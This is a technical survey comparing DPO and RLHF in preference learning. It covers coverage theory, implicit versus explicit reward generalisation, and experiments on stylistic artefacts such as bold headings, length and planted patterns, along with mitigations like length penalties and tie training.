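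Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the policy and the reward model are both expressive enough. They show that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too limited to represent the optimal policy, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward model is too limited. So anyone arguing for RLHF has to identify a specific way real training departs from the ideal. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, their early results suggested that it generalises beyond its training data about as well as PPO, but they called for more study.

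### Responses outside the dataset

No dataset contains every possible response, and the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Because probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of a rejected response raises the probability of others, and the loss does not control which ones.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalise this in Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which states that the policies PPO can produce are a proper subset of the policies that minimise the DPO loss. They are a subset because the implicit reward of the best policy for a reward model equals the model's own reward, up to a constant for each prompt that cancels within a pair. The policy's DPO loss therefore equals the reward model's loss. If the reward model fits the pairs as well as possible, that loss is the lowest possible, so every PPO solution is also a DPO solution.

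To show that the reverse fails, they use an example with three responses and no prompt. The reference model gives the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. The dataset has a single pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore minimises the loss, although it mostly produces a response that isn't in the dataset. PPO cannot arrive at this policy, because any positive probability on the third response makes the KL penalty infinite.

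The word "proper" depends on that zero probability. A language model normally gives every response some probability, however small. If the reference model does, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the best policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs as well as any other. The two sets are then the same, unless something else restricts the reward model. The remaining claim is about which of many equally good solutions training tends to find.

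Xu, Fu and colleagues test this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, using small neural networks as the policy and the reward model. Each prompt has one correct response, and the preference data covers only a few pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probability of some responses that were absent from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also wrongly gave high scores to some absent responses, but PPO still gave those responses low probabilities and learned the correct ones. Xu, Fu and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which PPO computes on samples from the policy and therefore applies outside the dataset too. PPO also did better than DPO in their experiments with language models.

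The toy problem does not involve style, and drifting towards unseen responses is a different fault from copying a habit that appears in thousands of training pairs. The first half of the theorem gives neither method an advantage in avoiding such copying, because a PPO solution fits the labels of the original pairs exactly as well as a DPO solution does. If that fit comes partly from favouring headings, the theorem gives no reason to expect PPO to stop favouring them.

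### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the three-response example relies on extreme assumptions. The first response always wins, which under the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. They assume instead that true rewards are bounded, and that the implicit reward is nearly right on average for responses drawn from the reference model. They then ask how well the data must cover the possible responses, using the ratio

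$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

Global coverage means that this inequality holds for every policy $\pi$, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. A policy could put all its probability on one response, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least the reciprocal of the smallest probability the reference model gives to any response. Local coverage requires the inequality only for policies within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{kl}}$ from the reference model, with a constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

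Without global coverage, DPO can fail completely even if its implicit reward is almost perfect on the responses in its training data. Suppose again that the reference model never produces the third response. Let $\beta = 0.1$, and let the implicit reward be too low by 0.01 for each of the other two. Each then gets $\exp(-0.01/0.1) \approx 0.905$ times its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. Because the reference model gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

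RLHF avoids this if its reward model is bounded. When all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most $2R$. The optimal policy's KL penalty cannot exceed that gain, so its divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, and only coverage within that distance matters. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the reward on responses from the reference model, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and to $C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for RLHF.

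The bound on the reward matters as much here as the sampling. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could score the third response arbitrarily high. They justify assuming a bound by noting that practitioners routinely clip or normalise reward scores, a step with no natural counterpart in DPO.

For a real language model, both constants may be too large for the comparison to be informative. In the triangle example, the reference model gave the correct solution a log-probability of −120, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $e^{120}$, or about $10^{52}$. The local constant can also be enormous. If a policy puts 1% of its probability on a response that is $e^{100}$ times more likely than it is under the reference model, this adds only about 1 to the KL divergence, and the theorem allows a divergence of 100 when $R = 5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Song and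 colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

Their practical proposal, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), is more useful for separating causes. It keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

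Nobody labels or scores HyPO's fresh samples, so any gain over DPO comes from limiting how far the model moves from the reference model. Song and colleagues trained two sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise posts, and GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries. The smaller model's win rate was 42.2% with DPO and 46.4% with HyPO, and the larger model's was 44.4% and 50.5%. HyPO also reduced the KL divergence from the reference model, from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. Song and colleagues also trained part of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered its score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarising, and Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better.

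None of these measurements shows whether the policy relied less on style. The log-linear model gives a reason to doubt it. For small changes in the weights, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac12\tilde\theta^\top V\tilde\theta$, where $V$ is the covariance of the features across the reference model's responses to a prompt. If the reference model also wrote the pairs, $\Sigma = 2V$, and the equation for the optimum becomes

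$$\Big(\frac{\beta^2}{4}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu$$

The penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the ratio of style to quality does not change. A stronger penalty therefore leads to fewer headings but also a smaller gain in quality. But when other models wrote the pairs, $V$ and $\Sigma$ need not be proportional, and the ratio can rise or fall.

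Moving probability to responses outside the dataset can also be beneficial. In a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, Song and colleagues trained on comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and an on-policy method raised the probability of the best response, which was outside those 50. When they removed the shared features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another, DPO moved probability to unseen responses regardless of their quality. Good generalisation thus depends on features that seen and unseen responses have in common. Stylistic habits such as using headings are also shared features, and a policy can carry them to new responses in the same way.

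### Rewarding tokens or meanings

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that bears more directly on artefacts. It compares two ways of getting a reward from a language model. An explicit reward model takes the hidden representation, a list of numbers the network computes from the prompt and the whole response, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights. The implicit reward is the scaled log ratio from DPO. Both can start from the same model and use the same pairs and loss.

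Their theory follows a single training step on a pair and calculates how it changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the formulas readable, it holds the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit reward model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\ h_{y_w} - h_{y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation and the brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The reward of $\bar y$ rises if its representation aligns more with the chosen response than with the rejected one. The words matter only through their effect on the representation, so a paraphrase with a similar representation gets a similar change.

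For the implicit reward, every token of $\bar y$ interacts with every token of the training responses. The chosen response contributes

$$\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{k,l}\,\big\langle h_{\bar y_{<k}},\ h_{y_{w,<l}}\big\rangle$$

and the rejected response contributes a similar sum with a minus sign. Each representation now covers the prompt and the text before one token. The coefficient $\rho_{k,l}$ depends on the two tokens themselves. Let $P$ be the model's next-token distribution at position $l$ of the chosen response and $Q$ the one at position $k$ of $\bar y$. Then

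$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_{w,l}] - P(\bar y_k) - Q(y_{w,l}) + \sum_v P(v)\,Q(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in both places the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly over other words. If the chosen response and $\bar y$ both have "yes", the coefficient is about $1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.52$. If $\bar y$ has "sure" instead, it is about −0.48. Rewarding one word can therefore lower the reward of its synonym, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other in the same place.

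The theory gives an exact result for one-token responses. Suppose the implicit and explicit reward models both fit the training pairs perfectly, and the test responses are tokens that never appeared in training. Each training step then changes the implicit rewards of any two such tokens for a given prompt by the same amount, so their order never changes and the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50%. The explicit model can still rank the tokens correctly if their representations separate good from bad.

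Razin and colleagues found an even larger failure in a simple experiment. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with various statements over ones that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Both types of model ranked these responses perfectly. On reworded responses, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

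An accuracy near zero means that the implicit rewards reversed the order, and the wording may explain this. Both reworded agreements begin with "My", as did two of the four original disagreements. A policy that has learned to avoid opening with "My" would rank these agreements too low. This supports the idea that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens, but different paraphrases might have brought accuracy closer to 50%.

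### Tests on six models

The larger tests used six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and tested them on 200 held-out pairs. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased or translated the held-out responses, and the labels stayed the same. Other tests used mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues treat as a change of domain. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

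| Test data | Change from training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | none | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback in French | wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback in Spanish | wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |

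Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones on all four versions of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.5 points for explicit models and 6.7 for implicit ones. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for explicit models and only 3.0 for implicit ones. These results show that implicit rewards are less accurate on chat responses, but not that rewording consistently hurts them more. Razin and colleagues would reply that the original test set already changes the wording, because new responses to similar requests use different words. That would explain the explicit models' lead before any paraphrasing, but it isn't the only possible explanation.

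When the domain changed, the implicit rewards did as well as the separate reward models or better. Razin and colleagues do not settle why, and say that reliance on tokens is only one of several factors that affect how reward models generalise.

The largest gap appeared after training on 1,000 mathematics pairs from RewardMATH instead. Explicit and implicit reward models both scored about 97% on held-out pairs from the same source, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Only the chosen solutions in the RewardBench pairs put the answer in a box, so the explicit models could have been recognising correct mathematics, preferring the box, or both. The box could also partly or wholly explain the implicit models' lead on these pairs after training on UltraFeedback. It can't explain their lead on code, which persisted after training on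 mathematics, at 74.0% to 60.4%.

Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes on the largest model. They gave an explicit reward model the average representation of all the response's tokens, and removed the reference model from the implicit reward. The pattern of results stayed the same, so neither difference explains it.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues proposed a different reason for RLHF's advantage. On many tasks, it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. RLHF first learns a fairly simple reward function, then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. DPO searches directly among all the policies the model can express, so it needs more data to find a good one.

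Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise, using DPO on both the original preference pairs and new on-policy pairs. To make the new pairs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. GPT-4o preferred the policies trained on the new pairs, although the reward model had learned from the original ones. As they reduced the data, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points.

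One of their controls used a dataset in which the starting model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. With this dataset, on-policy training from the starting model only matched offline DPO, but a round of on-policy training from the finished DPO policy still improved that policy. Differences between authors cannot explain the improvement, because the starting model wrote all the summaries. However, GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the improvement may partly reflect a closer match to GPT-4o's stylistic preferences.

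If their explanation is right, the on-policy advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It nearly vanished for two-word summaries, where the gain was at most about one point. It vanished entirely when the reward was ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human reference summary. Judging is no easier than writing in this case, because computing the score requires the reference summary, and a model that has the reference summary can output it.

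Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain differences between trained policies, but they deny that it explains why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin of $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the maximum factor is about 148. A correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion can therefore remain very unlikely to be generated even after the model has learned to rank it above incorrect ones.

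They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 pairs, implicit rewards distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models. The same policies generated no valid routes. Since the policies learned to judge routes without learning to generate them, the need to do both cannot be why implicit rewards are less accurate.

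Neither account easily explains all the results. The theorem about one-token responses shows that implicit rewards can fail badly even when responses are as short as possible, but Swamy and colleagues found almost no on-policy advantage with two-word summaries. Short summaries in training and testing may share enough words to avoid this failure, but neither group tested that explanation.

A preference for simple reward functions would not necessarily protect against artefacts, because "choose the response with the list" is a much simpler rule than any description of a good answer. Shi and colleagues prove a related result for a true reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, a reward model trained to use few features has an error of at most about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. Training the reward model this way helps to discard features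 that do not predict the label, but if headings do predict it, the model is likely to keep them.

### What the reward model inherits

The main objection to these arguments is that the reward model usually learns from the same pairs as DPO would. If an author's habits predict the labels, the reward model can learn to reward those habits, and PPO will then train the policy to produce them. In the emotion descriptions audited by *Style over Substance*, a simple text classifier identified a description's generator with 99.5% accuracy. The audit's fine-tuned model could therefore have relied on authorship, and it scored hardly better than a classifier given only the generators' names.

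Explicit reward models might even spread some artefacts more widely. According to Razin and colleagues, these models' advantage is that they generalise preferences to responses with different wording. A confident tone or exhaustive detail can also persist when the wording changes, so a reward model that has learned to favour either could reward it in any wording. And because Razin and colleagues measure accuracy against the dataset's own labels, some of the explicit models' lead on UltraFeedback could come from predicting GPT-4's stylistic preferences more accurately.

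Having one author does not solve the problem if the labeller is biased. Suppose one model writes both responses to every prompt, and 40% of its responses contain a list, independently of each other. The labeller always prefers a response with a list to one without, and tosses a coin if both or neither have one. Exactly one response has a list in $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 48\%$ of pairs. A rule that picks the list is right in all of these and in half of the other 52%, so its accuracy is

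$$0.48 + \tfrac12 \times 0.52 = 0.74$$

After labelling, 64% of chosen responses have a list, compared with 16% of rejected ones. Yet the propensity gap is zero, as it always is with one author, so Curci and colleagues' formula for pools would predict an accuracy of 0.5. The formula fails here because it assumes the labeller responds only to the features the policy should learn. Using one author removes differences between authors but not the labeller's bias.

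DPO and RLHF also have the same optimal policy under this bias. To keep the numbers finite, suppose the labeller prefers the list in 80% of the pairs where only one response has one. A reward model fitted to these labels scores a response with a list $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ points higher than one without. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing a list by $4^{10}$, or about a million, which raises the share of responses with a list from 40% to almost 100%. The choice between the methods affects only whether and how quickly the policy reaches this optimum.

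On-policy sampling can make the bias harder to see. In the earlier example, the labeller always prefers the list. If the policy now uses lists in 90% of its responses, only 18% of new pairs have exactly one response with a list, and the accuracy of the list rule falls to 0.59. At 99%, it falls to 0.51. An audit of these later pairs would suggest that lists hardly predict the label, even though the policy has already learned the preference.

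New preference labels can correct errors in a reward, but only if the labeller does not make the same errors. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a form of DPO that samples each batch of responses from the latest policy and collects new preference labels for it. Each batch improves the policy, which makes the next comparisons more informative, while the original dataset continues to limit offline learning. A fixed reward model scores the new responses without collecting new judgements about them.

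Suppose a reward model has learned to favour headings only because the stronger author used them, and people are indifferent to them. A policy trained with PPO against that fixed model will add more headings until the KL penalty stops it. Now suppose people label new pairs sampled from the policy. If headings don't accompany better answers in the policy's own output, answers with headings will win no more often than they lose. Further training on these labels can then remove the preference. But if people like headings, every new batch of labels will teach the policy to use them.

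## Experiments that plant a style difference or remove one

The log-linear model is only a guide to how a language model learns style, so its predictions need testing. Some researchers plant a style difference in the data to see how it affects the trained model. Others try to remove a style from the training signal and check whether the policy stops relying on it.

### Three bold headings against two

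Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, planted a simple difference, the number of bold headings in an answer. They added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response" to ordinary prompts and had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of headings, which a program checked. They then trained the same model on 16,384 of these examples. Because the model had written the answers itself, no other author's habits could enter the data.

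Geng and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two. The model's average number of headings on new prompts rose from 5.9 to 81.1. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1 instead. When both answers had three headings, it was 6.1, so DPO alone does not add headings. In the example they print, the trained model bolded almost every word separately.

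No answer in those pairs had more than three headings, and the model already wrote nearly twice that many. DPO could still push the number up because its loss depends only on how much the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. In the log-linear model, suppose the policy has a weight $\theta$ on the number of headings $n$, which multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{\theta n}$ before rescaling. With $\theta = 1$, the probability of an answer with three headings rises by a factor of about 2.7 relative to that of an answer with two. The loss measures only this change, but the same weight also raises the probability of an answer with 20 headings by a factor of $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, relative to that of an answer with five. Every pair favours more headings, so a larger weight always lowers the loss, and the weight keeps growing until training ends.

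Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the chosen answers themselves, so training on answers with three headings should move the model towards three. Geng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers with two headings lowered the average to 2.9, and on answers with three lowered it to 4.4. But answers with nine headings raised it to 24.6, so supervised fine-tuning can also push the count well above that in its training data. They don't explain this result. Because the figure is an average, a few answers with every word in bold could account for much of it.

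The size of the DPO effect partly reflects the design. Geng and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ and kept the one that did best on a validation set, where more headings counted as better, so 81.1 is probably near the top of the range. More importantly, the heading count was the only difference they built into the pairs, and they did not set it against answer quality. The prompts even included a request for bold sections. The experiment shows that DPO can learn a style from a tiny difference and exaggerate it far beyond the data, but it can't show that DPO would favor style over quality.

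### When correct answers carry a planted pattern

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted patterns in data where the chosen response was usually the correct one. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from responses marked individually as desirable or undesirable. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine tasks, and planted the pattern in 10% or 90% of the data.

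Some patterns were irrelevant features of the text. In one mathematics task, only correct solutions contained "the", "number" or "in". In a task that involved answering questions about a passage, correct answers contained a date. Other patterns limited the range of answers. For example, Shuieh and colleagues changed mathematics problems so that every answer lay between 1 and 5, and in another task they made "no answer" the chosen response.

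The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models. The first figure in each cell is for 10% planted data and the second for 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passages, keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
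| Passages, date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passages, "no answer" chosen | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two tasks, which combined an instruction with a special word at the end of each sentence, most models scored close to zero at both levels.

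Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are fairly robust in mathematics but can be more vulnerable to surface cues when answering from passages. The mathematics results fit this conclusion, apart from KTO's loss of 4.9 points when the answers were limited to a narrow range. The passage results fit less well, because DPO scored about 30% on all four passage tasks whether the pattern covered 10% or 90% of the data. Its low accuracy there needs another explanation, unless covering 10% of the data was already enough to cause the full drop. Across all nine tasks, making the pattern common lowered DPO's score by at most 3.0 points, but lowered fine-tuning's by as much as 35.7.

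This result may favour DPO only because the DPO models learned little from training. Shuieh and colleagues ran DPO for one pass over the data, and fine-tuning for three passes at nearly seven times the learning rate. With 10% planted data, DPO's accuracy on the four passage tasks ranged only from 30.5% to 31.1%, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. The results table does not include the starting models, so it can't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

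Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model has picked up a pattern. A model can learn to put "in" in every solution without losing accuracy, since nearly any solution in English could contain the word. Geng and colleagues measured the planted habit in the model's output but did not measure quality separately, while Shuieh and colleagues measured only quality. Testing the account requires measuring both in the same experiment.

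### Penalising length

Researchers had for some time been trying to remove one style feature, length. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogues that people had compared. The preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. That gap is about a twentieth of the standard deviation in length, yet the DPO model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

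Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a cost of $\alpha$ for every token. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this cost gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$, the new term adds 1 to the margin. At the start of training, this cuts the weight of the pair's gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

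With this term, average length stayed much closer to the starting model's. That alone is little evidence, since a per-token penalty would shorten almost any policy's answers. The effect on quality is more informative. Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred ones in the data. At the same average length, the penalised models' win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. But the unpenalised models in this comparison had a larger $\beta$, which kept them closer to the starting model. At the same $\beta$, the penalty made no significant difference to the win rate, even though the penalised models wrote shorter answers and GPT-4 tends to prefer long ones.

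Their training curves support the idea that length interferes with learning other features. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass over the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, its answers kept getting longer but its win rate did not improve. The penalised model improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that it had time to learn harder features because length was no longer an easy way to lower the loss. Likewise, in the log-linear model, pairs whose labels style already explains contribute less to learning about quality.

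They also checked where the preference for length appears. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the policy's own answers. An audit of the trained policy's rewards on its training data could therefore miss the problem. However, some of the correlation on the policy's own answers arises automatically, because the log ratio is positive on average at each token when a policy scores text it wrote itself. Longer answers therefore tend to score higher even if the policy has no preference for length.

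A later paper, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), argues that DPO's optimisation process is itself sensitive to length. The paper's modified loss made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance, especially in reasoning. If the argument is right, the preference for longer answers in the data explains only part of the doubling that Park and colleagues observed.

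A length penalty also corrects only for length. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an explicit formula for whatever it penalises, and such a formula is hard to write for a confident tone or a habit of opening with a compliment.

### Adding ties

Tie training changes the training data but not the loss function. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good, or nearly so, but differ in style. Moya and colleagues toss a coin to decide which response to mark as chosen and add the pair to the ordinary training data. Relying on style then lowers the loss on ordinary pairs but raises it on ties. They prove that adding ties reduces the weight on style in the log-linear model.

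In the earlier example with $\mu = (0.4,\,0.4)$, quality and style each had a weight of about $0.53/\beta$. Suppose 30% of the pairs are ties, with style differences twice as large as those in ordinary pairs. The equation for the optimum then gives weights of about $0.72/\beta$ for quality and $0.16/\beta$ for style. In this example, training on ties suppresses the style and restores most of the weight that quality had lost to it.

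To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues invented a hotel-booking task. Llama 3.2 1B reads about a user and two hotels and picks the better hotel. The correct choice depends on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, such as building age and lobby size, don't affect it, but in training the better hotels also had newer buildings and larger lobbies. They then tested the model on pairs where these seven attributes were unrelated to quality, and on pairs where the better hotel was worse on them.

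Ties made up 30% of the training pairs, or about 2,140 ties alongside 5,000 ordinary pairs. In these ties, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite extremes of the seven attributes. For comparison, another set of ties had attributes that still followed quality, so the two hotels looked much alike. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Attributes as in training | Unrelated to quality | Reversed |
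|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With similar-looking ties | 91.20 | 81.85 | 76.90 |
| With strongly contrasting ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Without ties, accuracy fell by 28 points when the correlation reversed, even though price, distance and the other relevant facts were still in the text. Adding contrasting ties reversed most of this drop and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test pairs. Because the ties contain almost no information about which hotel is better, this is good evidence that the model had been relying on the seven attributes.

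Not all of the gain comes from contrasting styles. Similar-looking ties raised accuracy on reversed hotels by 12.7 points, compared with 22.5 points for contrasting ties. On hotels with unrelated attributes, the two kinds of tie did almost equally well. Moya and colleagues think coin-toss labels on nearly equal hotels act as a mild general restraint on the model.

The model also still used the attributes, since otherwise all three accuracies in the last row would be about the same. Unrelated attributes did more harm than reversed ones, which can happen when a model relies weakly on style. Reversed attributes count against the better hotel, but only slightly when the two hotels are close in quality. Unrelated attributes can differ greatly between two close hotels, and can then lead the model to choose the worse one.

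Fewer ties can provide much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, Moya and colleagues raised the share of ties in the training data from zero to half, and accuracy on reversed hotels rose from 64.1% to 86.4%. The first increase, to 10% (about 560 pairs), accounted for 11.4 of those 22.3 points.

### Choosing which ties to add

The policy learns nothing about style from a tie if it already gives both responses the same implicit reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then use it to score a pool of ties. They keep the ties with the largest difference in implicit reward, which show the model's reliance on style most clearly. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

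Moya and colleagues tested this on a revised hotel task and an emoji task. The emoji task is closer to real preference data because it uses existing pairs of one safe and one unsafe response. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, which removes differences between authors. The researchers inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each response, and the safe response got more of them in about 97.5% of training pairs. Each tie consisted of a safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them.

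Both tasks had 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. Accuracy on reversed hotel pairs was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On reversed emoji pairs, it was 68.4% and 59.3%. It took more than 750 random ties to match the accuracy of 300 selected ties on hotels or 500 on emojis. In a single run, a larger model, Qwen3 4B, was also more accurate with selected ties than with random ones, at 62.6% against 27.2% on hotels and 71.1% against 63.4% on emojis.

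A model could also score well on reversed pairs by learning to prefer the response with fewer diamonds. Moya and colleagues therefore also tested pairs in which style was unrelated to quality, where any preference about style can only lower accuracy. The 500 selected ties again gave higher accuracy than random ones, with 92.9% against 85.7% on hotels and 81.3% against 77.5% on emojis. So the ties reduced the reliance on style rather than merely reversing it.

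In the emoji experiment, using all 2,000 ties raised accuracy on the pairs with unrelated diamonds from 71.1% to 84.0%, but lowered it on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected, because the diamonds did predict the label in training. These tests don't show whether the diamonds had kept the model from learning about safety or had merely outweighed what it had learned. Testing the original model on pairs without diamonds would help distinguish these possibilities.

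Adding ties after a model has learned the style works less well than training a new model with them. When Moya and colleagues continued training the original hotel model with all 2,000 ties, accuracy on pairs with unrelated attributes rose from 73.4% to 86.9%. But the average squared difference in reward between two responses that differed only in style also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. A new model trained with the same ties reached 95.8% accuracy and a squared difference of 0.48. Continued training may have enlarged all differences in reward, including those due to style. Either way, better accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped relying on the style.

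Accuracy in all the *Selective Tie Learning* tests on language models measures how the policy's implicit reward ranks two given responses. Moya and colleagues did not count the diamonds in the emoji model's own answers. The headings experiment suggests that this number could be large, but that experiment had no competing quality signal, so the two results can't simply be combined.

### Style that nobody planted

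The experimenter's choices strongly affect the size of the effect in a planted experiment. Without ties, the model in the original hotel task was right on 64.2% of reversed pairs, so quality outweighed style in most of them. In the revised task it was right on only 30.5%, so style usually outweighed quality. The two tasks used the same seven attributes and base model but differed in the format of the responses and the formula for quality.

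Planted patterns also tend to be very strong. The blue diamonds almost always predicted the label, whereas length predicted it only weakly in the audit of emotion descriptions. With a fixed pair of authors, however, many habits that each predict the label weakly can together predict it almost perfectly. Nobody has a list of these habits, and some of them accompany better answers. Curci and colleagues can only infer that such signals exist by comparing training on data from a single pair of models with training on data from a pool.

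Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, try to remove style as a whole without listing its features. They wanted models to answer questions about documents the models had recently been trained on. In each preference pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. A judge found that about two thirds of the rejected answers in one dataset were factually correct. Those pairs differed mainly in style, so ordinary DPO was teaching the model to avoid correct answers because of their phrasing.

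Their method reverses the labels on pairs that differ only in style and gives those pairs less weight. Suppose that, of every five pairs, two differ in both fact and style and three differ only in style. Each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3. If the style difference is the same in every pair, its total effect at the start of training is $2 - 3 \times \tfrac23 = 0$, and only the factual difference remains. Random labels would make the style-only pairs neutral on average, as in tie training, but would not offset the style difference in the other two pairs.

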